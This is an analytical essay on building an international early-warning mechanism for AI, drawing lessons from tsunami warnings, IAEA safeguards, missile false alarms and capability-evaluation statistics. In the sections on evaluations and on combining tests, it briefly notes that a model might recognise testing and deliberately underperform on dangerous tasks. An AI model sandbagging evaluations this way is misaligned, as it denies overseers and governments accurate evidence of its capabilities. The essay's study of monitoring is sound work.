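# Can an international early-warning mechanism for AI work? Lessons from climate assessment and nuclear monitoring

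## What early warning requires

An early warning is notice of a coming or growing danger that reaches decision-makers while they can still reduce the harm. Governments have built international systems to warn each other of tsunamis, epidemics and nuclear accidents. The closest equivalent for artificial intelligence (AI) is the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN AI Panel), whose 40 experts the General Assembly appointed in February 2026. The United Nations' *FAQ* about the Panel describes its role as an "early-warning system and evidence engine".

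A group that synthesises existing research on non-military AI and reports once a year can fairly be called an "evidence engine". Its claim to be an "early-warning system" is harder to accept, because a yearly review of other people's research could easily miss a danger that grows in weeks. The issue has some urgency because on 23 November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked governments to agree a framework for managing AI risks within a year and called for more openness about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Climate and nuclear institutions have decades of experience with some of the work an early-warning system would have to do.

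### Five steps

The UN's disaster-reduction office, UNDRR, has a standard definition. In UNDRR's *Early warning system* an effective system may have four elements: knowledge of the risk, detection and forecasting, communication of the warning by an official source, and preparedness to respond. For an international body it helps to cut the process a little differently, into five steps:

- **Observe.** A person or an instrument picks up a sign of danger.
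- **Interpret.** Experts work out what the sign means and how sure they are.
- **Decide to warn.** Someone with the authority to speak chooses to do so, usually on incomplete evidence.
- **Transmit.** The message reaches the people who can do something about the danger.
- **Act.** Those people do it.

The decision to warn is a separate step because the scientists in international bodies who understand the sign often have no authority to announce it. Knowledge of the risk comes before all five steps, since nobody can watch for a danger without some idea of what it looks like.

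Each step depends on the ones before it. If each of the five steps works nine times in ten, independently of the others, the whole chain works about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). If any one step never works, the chain never works. The delays also add up. Every hour that experts spend interpreting a sign shortens the lead time, which is the time between the warning and the harm. The lead time has to be longer than the time people need to respond.

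The Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004 is the textbook case. An earthquake off northern Sumatra set off alarms at the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center in Hawaii, which the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) runs. According to the timeline in NOAA (2004), the alarms went off at 3:07 p.m. Hawaii time and the centre issued its first bulletin at 3:14. The bulletin correctly reported no tsunami threat to the Pacific coasts, but those were the only coasts the centre served. A second bulletin, at 4:04, mentioned a possible tsunami near the epicentre. The waves reached Sri Lanka, India and Thailand at about 4:45, a time that NOAA had yet to verify. This was roughly 100 minutes after the first alarm and 40 minutes after the second bulletin.

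The 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami killed approximately 228,000 people, according to Senesac and Romano's *The Indian Ocean Tsunami of 2004*. The Pacific warning centre's message reached Indonesia and Australia but not India, Sri Lanka or the Maldives. A US official explained in the Los Angeles Times' *Across the Globe, a Warning Sounded* that those three countries did not receive it because they were outside the Pacific system. The centre's director said that his staff had no "contacts in our address book for anybody in that part of the world" (quoted in Salon, 2004). Senesac and Romano describe a centre that would rather issue an unnecessary warning than miss a necessary one.

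The missing contacts were enough to defeat the warning, but supplying them alone would not have made it work. *26 December disaster*, by the UN's disaster-reduction programme of the time (ISDR), found serious failures in all four elements of early warning. The region had almost no tsunami monitoring, and people on the coasts had no escape routes and little idea of what to do. Staff also could not easily improvise a channel during the emergency. Senesac and Romano credit them with alerting East Africa "well in advance", but in NOAA's timeline the conference call with the US embassies in Madagascar and Mauritius began at 10:15 p.m., seven hours after the alarms, when the waves had already passed Mauritius.

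### Assessment, notification, inspection and remote monitoring

People who call for international oversight of AI often run together four activities that yield different information at very different speeds.

| Activity | What happens | What it depends on | Time to a result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assessment | Experts judge what the published evidence shows | Research that others have already done | Years |
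| Notification | A state or company reports a specific accident or incident | The willingness of whoever had the accident | Hours to days |
| Inspection | Outsiders visit a site, check records and take measurements | The consent of the host | Weeks to months |
| Remote monitoring | Instruments at a distance record signals from an event | A signal that travels | Minutes to days |

Governments can learn from an assessment that a danger is growing over a decade. Assessments are a poor way to learn about recent events, because their authors wait for researchers to finish their studies and then need time to weigh them. Notification is much faster, but it starts only after something has gone wrong, so it mainly helps people the harm has not yet reached or who might repeat the mistake. Inspectors can find things that nobody chose to report, if they can get to the right site. Remote monitoring works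 without the cooperation of the party being monitored, but it cannot detect a danger that gives off no signal.

People who want "an IPCC for AI" are asking for assessment, while those who want "an IAEA for AI" are mostly asking for inspection. The UN AI Panel does assessment, but it can also publish short briefs between its annual reports. The first brief, dated 21 September 2026, covered incidents from May to July of that year.

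### The climate and nuclear institutions

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses published climate research. It does no research of its own and runs no weather stations. The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded it in 1988. Nearly all the world's governments are members, but scientists, most of them unpaid volunteers, write the reports and state how confident they are in each main finding. The IPCC may describe what different policies would do, but it may not recommend one, and no government has to act on its findings. A full round of reports takes five to seven years. The IPCC's procedures are for scheduled reports on topics that governments have agreed in advance, and they provide no obvious way to issue an urgent alert.

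The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which opened in Vienna in 1957 and has about 180 member states, both carries out inspections and receives notifications. Its founders tasked it with promoting the peaceful use of nuclear technology and checking that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Under the checking system, called safeguards, states keep accounts of their nuclear material, and IAEA inspectors compare the accounts with what they find on site. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. The inspectors' rights come from agreements with each state, and they cannot force entry. The agency cannot punish states either, but its board of 35 governments can report a state to the UN Security Council, which decides whether to respond. Since 1986 a separate convention has obliged its parties to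 notify the agency of nuclear accidents whose effects could cross a border.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) is responsible for remote monitoring for nuclear tests, but it does not formally exist yet. The treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, opened for signature in 1996, and more than 180 states have signed it. It enters into force only when 44 named states have all ratified it, and several, including the United States and China, have not. In the meantime, a preparatory commission in Vienna, which most people call the CTBTO, runs a network of more than 300 stations that monitor for explosions underground, in the oceans and in the air, and sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. The commission sends the data and its own analysis to member states. It may not declare that a country has tested a bomb, because the treaty leaves that judgement to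 governments, and it may not send inspectors to the site until the treaty is in force.

None of the three carries out all five steps. Each makes its own observations or uses others', interprets them to some degree, and leaves action to governments.

### Frontier models, agents and evaluations

An AI model is a program that has learned from data how to produce text, code, images or other outputs. *Frontier models* are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Few organisations can build them. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) reported that private companies produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025, and that institutions in the United States accounted for 59 such models, those in China for 35 and those in the rest of the world for 13. Most governments, including many in rich countries, lack the expertise to assess the most capable systems for themselves.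 A few firms therefore hold much of the information a warning body would want.

An *AI agent* is a system that can plan and act towards a goal, using tools, with little human direction. *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (UN News, in Global Issues, 2026) contrasts agents with chatbots, which respond to questions or instructions. If someone asks a chatbot how to find a weakness in a computer network, it writes an answer. An agent with the right tools can scan the network, read the results, write and run a program to exploit what it found, and try something else if that fails. A person may see none of this until it is over. This leaves a warning system less time between the first sign of trouble and the harm.

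A *capability evaluation* is a test of whether an AI system can do something dangerous. Testers might, for example, build a copy of a company's network, cut it off from the internet and see whether the model can break in. Several developers have set *capability thresholds*, levels of dangerous ability at which they say extra safeguards apply, and they use evaluations to judge whether a new model has reached one. These tests are the closest thing AI has to the seismometers in Hawaii, with two large differences. The companies that build the models also design most of the tests and decide which results to share. And a model may recognise that it is being tested, which, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, makes it possible for the model to score low deliberately on dangerous tasks.

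### The evidence dilemma

According to the Panel, policymakers face what it calls the *evidence dilemma* because evidence about AI lags behind the technology. They need evidence before they make consequential decisions, but "by the time the evidence exists, it might be too late to make ...".

A study it cites gives some idea of the lag. The length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete has been doubling every four to seven months, or growing roughly three- to eightfold a year. At that rate, an assessment based on year-old experiments would describe systems that could only complete tasks a third to an eighth as long as current systems can. Software tasks are not the whole of AI, and the trend may not last, but a body that waits for settled literature will usually describe systems that are already out of date.

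The staff in Hawaii faced the same problem over a matter of hours. They first estimated the earthquake's magnitude at about 8.0 and raised it to 8.5 an hour later. At 7:25 p.m., more than two and a half hours after the waves had hit Sri Lanka, Harvard seismologists reported 8.9 and the centre received its first sea-level reading from the Indian Ocean. A few minutes later the centre e-mailed tsunami scientists that a destructive tsunami had occurred. The evidence was now firm because the disaster had already happened, and the centre's source was a Reuters news story.

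The Panel judged the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable". Its suggested responses include testing in more realistic environments, methods for examining what goes on inside a model, and monitoring systems after their release, partly through incident reports. These would help with observing and interpreting, and would shorten the wait for good evidence without removing it. A warning body would therefore still need a rule for when to speak before the evidence is good.

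### Three tests

The five steps suggest three questions to ask of any institution that claims to give early warning, whether about climate, nuclear material or AI.

An early-warning body must be able to observe developments and interpret them. It may have its own instruments, a right to enter buildings, or only what others choose to publish, and it needs people who can make sense of the information. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, notes that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. That is a case for pooling information across borders, though the pool's value would depend on what companies and governments contribute.

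A warning must reach someone with the power to act while there is still time to respond. An institution can know of a danger and still warn too late because its rules require a vote, a member state has to agree to the wording, or the next report is not due for months.

An early warning is useful only if governments believe it. Their belief depends on both political legitimacy and scientific credibility, which can conflict. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* notes that governments grant legitimacy to institutions that seem responsive to their priorities, while credibility requires freedom to present evidence that governments would rather not hear. Giving governments a larger part in the process may make them readier to accept the result, but it also gives them a chance to soften it and takes time, so the warning may come too late. Even a warning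 that everyone believes can fail if no one has prepared a response, as on the coasts of the Indian Ocean, where people had no designated place to go.

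## Deciding what to detect, how soon, and how many false alarms to accept

Before it starts monitoring, a warning body has to decide what counts as a danger, how quickly it must detect one, and what error rate it will accept. The IAEA has set numerical values for all three.

### How the IAEA defines a diversion

Safeguards inspectors look for the *diversion* of nuclear material to weapons. Large plants can never account for every gram, so the IAEA had to decide how much missing material would matter. Its 2022 safeguards glossary defines this *significant quantity* as the approximate amount of material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive "cannot be excluded". The figure for plutonium is 8 kg. For highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20% uranium-235, it is the amount that contains 25 kg of that isotope. Both figures allow for material that a weapon-maker would lose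 in processing, so they differ from the critical mass, the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction.

The second number is the *conversion time*, the agency's estimate of how long a state would need to turn each kind of material into the finished metal parts of a weapon. The agency makes this estimate deliberately pessimistic by assuming that the state has already built the plants it needs, tested the process on substitute materials and made all the non-nuclear parts. Inspectors should discover a diversion in roughly the conversion time. The table lists the conversion times beside the detection goals from the IAEA's 2001 glossary.

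| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Detection goal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg plutonium or 25 kg uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, in unused fuel, pure compounds or scrap | The same | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in used reactor fuel | The same | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium below 20% enrichment | 75 kg uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

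The rows are ordered by how much work remains. A state that has taken metal only needs to shape it. Used fuel is intensely radioactive, and the state must first separate the plutonium from it chemically. Low-enriched uranium needs further enrichment, which takes longest.

In the last three rows the goal matches the slow end of the conversion range, with three weeks rounded up to a month. A state that worked at the fast end could therefore have its weapon parts ready before inspectors noticed anything. For metal, the goal is three or four times as long as the conversion time. Inspectors have some extra time because the conversion time excludes transport and final assembly of the weapon, but the one-month goal for metal looks more like a compromise with cost than a figure derived from physics. The agency also sets longer goals for states where it has concluded that there is no undeclared nuclear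 material.

Cost also affects how much material the IAEA sets out to detect. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, notes that the US Department of Energy uses a threshold of 4 kg of plutonium and the IAEA uses 8 kg, because they make different assumptions about the adversary. A state that diverted 5 kg would therefore exceed the American threshold but not the international one. If the IAEA adopted the American figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often. Moore describes the agency as chronically underfunded and any change to the figure as politically charged.

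Third, inspectors choose target probabilities for detecting a diversion and for raising a false alarm. When they plan how many items to measure, they aim for a 90% chance of detecting a diversion where they want a "high" probability and 20% where a "low" one is enough. They usually accept at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, in which the statistics point to missing material although nobody has taken any. The agency keeps this rate low because its staff have to investigate every false alarm.

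An alarm at this stage also leads to further inquiry rather than an accusation. Inspectors first record a mismatch in the accounts as a *discrepancy*. If it amounts to a significant quantity or more, they class it as a possible *anomaly* and look for an innocent explanation. A state also creates an anomaly if it refuses to let inspectors in. This rule is useful for any body that depends on information from others, because it makes withholding information a reason to investigate further.

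### Four false missile alarms

Missile warning crews have much less time. A Soviet land-based missile had a flight time of about 30 minutes, and a submarine-launched missile had less, according to *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), in which two US senators reported to the Senate Armed Services Committee on a run of false alarms. A president would have had three to seven of those minutes to decide whether to retaliate, according to a memoir quoted in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012).

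On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air defence command, showed a massive Soviet attack. Test software simulating an attack had somehow fed the live display. The same picture appeared at the Pentagon and at the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the American bombers. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without the president on board. NORAD staff contacted the radar sites, which had detected no missiles, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*. Satellite data did not confirm an attack either. NORAD judged that there was no attack eight minutes after the test data appeared, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*, or six minutes after, according to another account by the Union of Concerned Scientists.

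The memoir is by Robert Gates, who later became US defence secretary. He recalled that the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, took a call at three in the morning reporting 250 missiles, then another reporting 2,200. A third call cancelled the alarm one minute before Brzezinski meant to telephone the president. The National Security Archive dates the calls to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates them to 3 June 1980.

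The alarm of 3 June 1980 came from a faulty 46-cent chip. NORAD constantly sent filler messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were working. These messages had the same format as a real attack report, with zeros for the number of missiles, and the chip turned some of the zeros into twos. At about 2:26 a.m. SAC's screen showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch, and the duty controller had the bomber crews start their engines as a precaution.

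Within minutes every command post had concluded that the data were wrong. According to Hart and Goldwater, they did so because the satellites and radars had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and different command posts were receiving different numbers. NORAD could not see what it was sending to the other posts. Three days later its engineers reproduced the fault, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

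On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided in less than five minutes that the reports were false, according to Daily Kos' *World War III almost happened on this day 30 years ago* (2013). His training had led him to expect an overwhelming first strike, and five missiles would have done little damage. He also distrusted the satellite technology, and Physics Today's *nuclear false alarm* mentions that ground radar showed nothing unusual. This was weaker evidence than it sounds, because the radar would have picked up real missiles only some minutes later. Petrov said his decision was partly a guess. The satellite had detected sunlight reflecting off cloud tops.

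The fourth case involved a real rocket, which Norwegian and American scientists launched on 25 January 1995 to study the northern lights. Officers at the Olenegorsk radar station in north-western Russia saw an object whose altitude and range resembled those of a Trident II, an American submarine missile. The crew did not know about the launch, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Norwegian Rocket Incident (The Black Brant Scare)* (2022). A former Russian diplomat says in Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) that the alert reached President Yeltsin's "nuclear briefcase" before officials in Moscow recognised the mistake.

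Experts disagree about how dangerous this was. In the BBC's *Somebody perhaps decided to test us* (2026), the nuclear disarmament researcher Pavel Podvig rates the danger "three out of 10" and suggests that officials may have staged the scene with the briefcase a day later. Russia had still not disclosed the details after ten years, according to PONARS Eurasia's *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch*, so there is no firm figure for how many minutes were available. The Russian military said the system had worked, because it identified the rocket as harmless in time. The alarm would probably have been prevented if notice of the launch had reached the radar crew.

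### How a warning system lives with false alarms

These four cases are famous because they went unusually far. Whenever American sensors picked up something that needed an explanation, the command posts held a telephone conference. Hart and Goldwater counted 3,703 routine conferences between January 1979 and June 1980, and another 147, almost two a week, about detections that might have been a threat to North America.

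Only four of these led to the next stage, a *threat assessment conference* with senior officers. (*NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), from the GAO, Congress's auditor, lists five because it includes the repeat on 6 June.) One of the four, in October 1979, began when a radar registered a falling piece of an old rocket as a missile off the coast of Oregon. William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, told Brzezinski that the incident had made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call*. The final stage was a *missile attack conference* with the president, and nobody had ever called one.

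All of these alarms were false. The system could tolerate so many because the first responses used few resources and were easy to reverse. A conference takes a few minutes of some officers' time. Starting a bomber's engines uses fuel, but the crew can turn them off again. The senators also recommended that the officers who judge whether an attack is under way remain separate from those who respond to it, since both jobs would have to be done under extreme pressure.

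The checks worked when they drew on a different source. In 1979 the same false data reached the screens at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon, so having several screens did not help. Satellites and radars provided separate evidence, because a satellite detects the heat of a rocket motor and a radar detects a solid object. Few things other than a missile would produce both signals in the right order. After June 1980, SAC's duty officers had instructions that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's messages with data directly from the sensors before alerting the bombers.

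Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, is more pessimistic about the same record. In the National Security Archive's summary of his argument, the outcome could have been worse if a Soviet missile test had happened at the same time or if relations with Moscow had been more tense. This is plausible, because the Union of Concerned Scientists says low tension in 1979 made the staff sceptical from the start, and they would have been more likely to believe the same screens during a crisis. The opposite risk is failing to respond to a real attack. Hart and Goldwater asked whether controllers who were busy tracing stray data could have dealt with a real attack that followed it. Marshall Shulman, a senior adviser at the State Department, said he was disturbed by "complacency" about false alerts.

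### Why most alarms about rare dangers are false

A good test can still produce mostly false alarms if the danger is rare. Suppose that developers release 100 frontier models in a year and that two of them are truly dangerous. A test flags 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones, which are the error rates that the IAEA uses when it wants a high chance of detection. All of these figures are hypothetical for AI, and nobody knows the real ones. On average the test flags 1.8 of the two dangerous models and 4.9 of the 98 safe ones. The share of alarms that are true is

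1.8 / (1.8 + 4.9) ≈ 27%.

The test gives the right answer for about 95 models out of 100, but almost three out of four alarms are false because safe models outnumber dangerous ones 49 to 1. More generally, if a fraction *p* of models is dangerous, and the test flags a fraction *s* of the dangerous models and a fraction *f* of the safe ones, the share of alarms that are true is *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*). If only one model in a thousand is dangerous, that share falls below 2% for the same test. No missile attacks occurred in 1979 and 1980, so every alarm in those years would have been false however good the sensors were.

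A second test changes the result a great deal, but the effect depends on how the body combines the two tests. Both tests in the table below have the same error rates as before.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Dangerous models flagged (of 2) | Safe models flagged (of 98) | Share of alarms that are true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One test | 1.80 | 4.90 | 27% |
| Two independent tests, both positive | 1.62 | 0.25 | 87% |
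| Two independent tests, at least one positive | 1.98 | 9.56 | 17% |
| Two overlapping tests, both positive | 1.62 | 2.45 | 40% |

If an alarm requires both tests to be positive, false alarms almost disappear. This need not be expensive, since the testers can run the second test only on the six or seven models a year that test positive on the first. But requiring both raises the share of dangerous models missed from 10% to 19%. A body that worried mainly about misses would raise an alarm if either test was positive, and would then have to investigate more than eleven models a year to find two dangerous ones.

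The last row assumes that the tests are not independent, and that the second wrongly flags half of the safe models that the first wrongly flagged, perhaps because the same people designed both. This removes most of the benefit of the second test. Misses can overlap in the same way. A model that recognises when it is being tested, and deliberately does badly, may go unflagged by two different tests. For AI, the closest equivalent to combining satellite and radar would be to combine two kinds of evidence that fail in different ways, such as a laboratory test and reports of what a model has done in use.

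A warning body may reasonably accept alarms even if only 27% of them are true. Each true alarm then comes with about 2.7 false ones, so responding to all of them is worthwhile if responding to a true alarm prevents more than 2.7 times as much harm as responding to a false one causes. If the response is another week of testing, that condition is easy to meet. If the response is to withdraw a model that millions of people use, it is less clear that the condition is met. The missile crews arrived at much the same arrangement, taking minor steps on weak evidence and requiring much stronger evidence before doing anything irreversible.

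### Who sets the thresholds for AI

The hypothetical test assumed that somebody had already decided which models are dangerous. That decision is much harder for AI than it was for plutonium. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that engineers in the nuclear and aerospace industries can specify and bound the ways a system might fail. They cannot do this for frontier AI, which is general-purpose and operates in open-ended environments. A model that is good at finding weaknesses in software can help a hospital repair its network or help a criminal break into it. The danger also depends on the tools people connect to the model and how well the likely targets defend themselves.

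With no agreed figure, developers set their own thresholds. Sixteen signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and companies have since published frameworks for handling dangerous capabilities. Governments have mostly left the method to the companies. For example, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "state of the art" risk modelling but does not define the term, and Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on what would qualify.

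OpenAI's framework has two levels, High and Critical. In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026), the company treated a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time, as a precaution. In *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026), it named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level. For early warning, OpenAI was right not to wait for proof in February. But the second announcement came only seven months after the first, which leaves governments little time to prepare for the higher level after hearing about the lower one.

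The arrangements for AI differ from the nuclear ones at every stage. The IAEA publishes one set of significant quantities, which a state under inspection cannot change for itself, and its inspectors have a legal right to check the state's accounts on site. In AI, the developer typically defines the threshold, designs most of the tests and judges whether its own model has crossed it. Outsiders can test the model beforehand largely at the developer's invitation. Companies may also set different thresholds, so the same model could cross one company's threshold but not another's. A company that declares a threshold crossed takes on the cost of extra safeguards, which gives it a reason to decide that a borderline model falls short.

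The IAEA's numbers also reflect more than science. The agency and the US Department of Energy differ by a factor of two over plutonium, and the agency's figure is hard to change partly because of money. But everyone can see the disagreement because both figures are in kilograms, whereas the labels "High" and "Critical" have no unit. The nuclear figures have also lasted. Moore quotes a colleague who traces the ones for uranium to the agency's first glossary, in 1980.

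Some researchers want to put AI thresholds on a firmer basis by borrowing from nuclear engineering. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a reactor safety study that broke a catastrophic accident into smaller failures, gave each a probability and combined them into an overall risk. An equivalent for AI would trace the steps of, for example, an attack on a power grid and estimate how much a model raises the chance of success at each step. A threshold could then be a probability of harm, which companies and governments could compare. Jackson and colleagues discuss two such proposals and list many open questions about evidence, validation and responsibility, so neither is likely to produce an agreed number soon.

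### How much lead time an annual report gives

An agreed threshold would define how much ability is too much, but not how soon it must be detected. The IAEA also has a timetable for detection, which depends on how long a state would need to make a weapon. For AI, there may be very little time between when a model reaches a dangerous level and when somebody misuses it, so a useful warning has to come while the ability is still growing, and that requires knowing how fast it grows.

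One measure is the *time horizon*, from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Anthropic, an AI developer, wrote in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that the horizon was doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, which is the fast end of the range that the UN AI Panel cites, the horizon would grow eightfold between annual reports. If each report excludes evidence from the six months before publication, its newest evidence will be 18 months old just before the next report comes out, and the horizon would have grown about 23-fold in that time.

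The same arithmetic gives the level at which a body should issue a warning. Suppose that the danger begins when AI systems can complete tasks of 160 hours, about a month of full-time work, and that governments need six months to prepare. Nobody has established that 160 hours is a dangerous level, and it serves here only as an example. A body that can speak at any time should warn when the horizon reaches

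160 / 2^(6/4) ≈ 57 hours.

A body that reports once a year may have to wait up to 12 months for its next chance to speak. To be sure of leaving governments their six months, it has to allow for 18 months of growth and warn at

160 / 2^(18/4) ≈ 7 hours.

The annual body therefore has to extrapolate much further, and small errors in the trend matter more. If the horizon actually doubles every seven months, a system with a seven-hour horizon will reach the dangerous level in about 31 months instead of 18. Governments that had prepared for the earlier date might well consider the warning a false alarm. For a system with a 57-hour horizon, the same mistake moves the date by only four and a half months.

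A faster body would run into a measurement problem. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR called measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current set of tasks. The 57-hour trigger is far above that limit. If time horizons doubled every four months, they would take about 13 months to grow from 16 hours to 160, and during that time a government could not tell from those tasks whether it had a year or a month left before models reached 160 hours. Longer tasks would help, but someone has to design them and time skilled people doing them before models can complete tasks of that length.

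## Inspection by consent: what nuclear safeguards found and missed

The IAEA can apply its significant quantities and detection goals only to material that its inspectors can find and measure. They do this well at sites a state has declared, but most states that broke the rules did the important work at undeclared sites, and the first news of it usually came from outside the agency.

### How safeguards work

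Safeguards have been compulsory for the Non-Proliferation Treaty's members without nuclear weapons since the treaty took effect in 1970. In Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), the arms-control scholar Trevor Findlay calls the system "the most radical impingement on national sovereignty yet devised". He argues that states accept it as part of a bargain that gives them an orderly regime that binds others too, and help with peaceful nuclear technology.

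The work starts with paperwork. The state declares what nuclear material it has, how much and where, and sends the agency the design of each plant that handles it. Inspectors compare the design with the building, partly to look for pipes or doors through which someone could remove material unseen. The plant's staff then keep accounts, stop at regular intervals to take stock, and report the results. Inspectors check the balance:

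missing material = (opening stock + receipts) − (shipments + closing stock)

For finished fuel assemblies, the difference between the recorded and physical stock should be exactly zero, because inspectors can count them. In a plant that handles liquids or powders, the difference is almost never zero, because some material sticks to the pipes and every measurement has an error. For plants that extract plutonium from used fuel, the agency expects a standard error of about 1%. A large plant might separate 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, so the standard error on its annual balance would be about 80 kg. For inspectors to have a 90% chance of detecting a loss, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the loss would have to be about 2.9 times that error, or 234 kg, which is 29 significant quantities. If the plant took stock every month, the smallest loss they could detect this reliably within a single month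 would fall to about 20 kg, which is still more than two significant quantities.

Accounting therefore needs support from seals and cameras. An inspector who has measured the contents of a container closes it with a seal that nobody can remove without leaving traces, and a camera records whether anyone moves the container. If the seal is intact at the next visit, the inspector can rely on the old measurement. The agency calls this *continuity of knowledge*. Georgia Tech's *This travel case holds a toolkit containing equipment for inspecting nuclear facilities* describes it as a chain of verification over time, which is lost when someone breaks the seals or removes the cameras. Inspectors then have to measure everything again, and they may not be able to find all of it.

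The agency has roughly 200 inspectors, by Findlay's count. In 2024 its staff carried out more than 3,000 field checks at over 1,300 sites, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. They count and weigh items, measure their radiation and take samples for the laboratory. They also wipe surfaces with cotton cloths to pick up dust. An enrichment plant sheds uranium particles too small to see, and a laboratory can measure the isotopes in a single one. If a plant declares that it enriches uranium to 5% and its dust contains particles at 20%, the discrepancy needs an explanation. Cleaning rarely removes every particle, so the method can reveal work that stopped years earlier.

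Agency staff follow up any inconsistencies and draw a conclusion for each state every year. In 2024 they drew conclusions for 175 of the 190 states under safeguards. If a serious question remains, the director general reports it to the Board of Governors, which decides by vote. The Board can find that a state has broken its agreement, or that the agency cannot verify that all the material is still in peaceful use. Neither finding requires proof that the state is making a weapon.

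### Four discoveries, 1991 to 2007

The table covers four discoveries and the loss of access in Iran since 2025.

| Case | Who found out, and how | How long after the work began | What the IAEA could then prove |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Iraq, 1991 | A defector and US intelligence, followed by inspectors with special post-war powers | About 9 years | A large undeclared enrichment programme, and soon afterwards work on a weapon design |
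| North Korea, 1992 | IAEA inspectors, from samples taken at a declared site | About 3 years | More rounds of plutonium separation than North Korea had declared, but not how much plutonium |
| Iran (Natanz), 2002 | An exile group, at a press conference | About 17 years after centrifuge work began, and one or two after construction started | First the existence of the plant, then undeclared enrichment tests elsewhere |
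| Syria, 2007 | Israeli and US intelligence | About 6 years | By 2011, that the destroyed building was "very likely" a reactor |
| Iran, since June 2025 | The IAEA, when it lost access | At once | The approximate stock before the strikes, but not its present size or location |

Iraq had accepted safeguards in the 1970s. Inspectors visited its nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year, but they went only to the buildings where Iraq had declared nuclear material. In other buildings on the site, Iraqi scientists were working on enrichment, and they had secretly separated a few grams of plutonium. They were also building a full-scale enrichment plant at Tarmiya, which no inspector had visited. The plant used *calutrons*, large magnets that separate heavy uranium atoms from light ones. The United States had abandoned this method after the Second World War because it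 was inefficient, and few people were looking for it.

As late as November 1990, inspectors found all of Iraq's declared enriched uranium in place. This was correct but did not cover the hidden programme. After Iraq lost the Gulf War, the Security Council gave the agency the right to go anywhere in the country. An Iraqi engineer who had defected told US officials about the calutrons. In June 1991, inspectors photographed trucks carrying the equipment away while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. Iraq admitted to the programme nine days later.

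In North Korea the agency made the discovery itself. In May 1992 the government declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion, in 1990. Inspectors took samples from the plant's equipment and its waste. One of the isotopes in plutonium, plutonium-241, decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Chemical separation removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since then shows when the separation took place. After *t* years the ratio of americium-241 to plutonium-241 is approximately

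2^(*t*/14.3) − 1,

or about 5% after one year, 10% after two and 16% after three. The North Korean samples gave several dates between 1989 and 1991, so there had been more than one round of separation. The plutonium in the waste also did not match the plutonium that the government had shown to the inspectors.

The samples could not show whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms. To find out, the agency asked in February 1993 for a *special inspection* of two waste sites that North Korea had not declared. North Korea refused, and the agency had no means of enforcing its right of entry. In March, North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty. In 1994 it unloaded the fuel from its reactor without letting inspectors record where each rod had been, which destroyed the best remaining evidence.

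The National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exile opposition group, publicly revealed the Natanz site in central Iran at a press conference in Washington in August 2002. Western intelligence services reportedly knew about it already. Inspectors first visited in February 2003 and found a centrifuge plant under construction. Iran had not necessarily broken a rule by building it without declaring it, because the reporting rule that then applied to Iran required it to submit a plant's design only about 180 days before nuclear material arrived, and Natanz had not received any.

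The clear breach was at Kalaye Electric, a workshop in Tehran where Iran had tested centrifuges with uranium gas. Iran delayed sampling there for months and renovated the building, but the samples inspectors took in August 2003 still contained enriched uranium. In October Iran admitted to the tests. In November the agency reported that Iran had concealed its centrifuge programme for 18 years, but said it had so far seen no evidence of a link to weapons.

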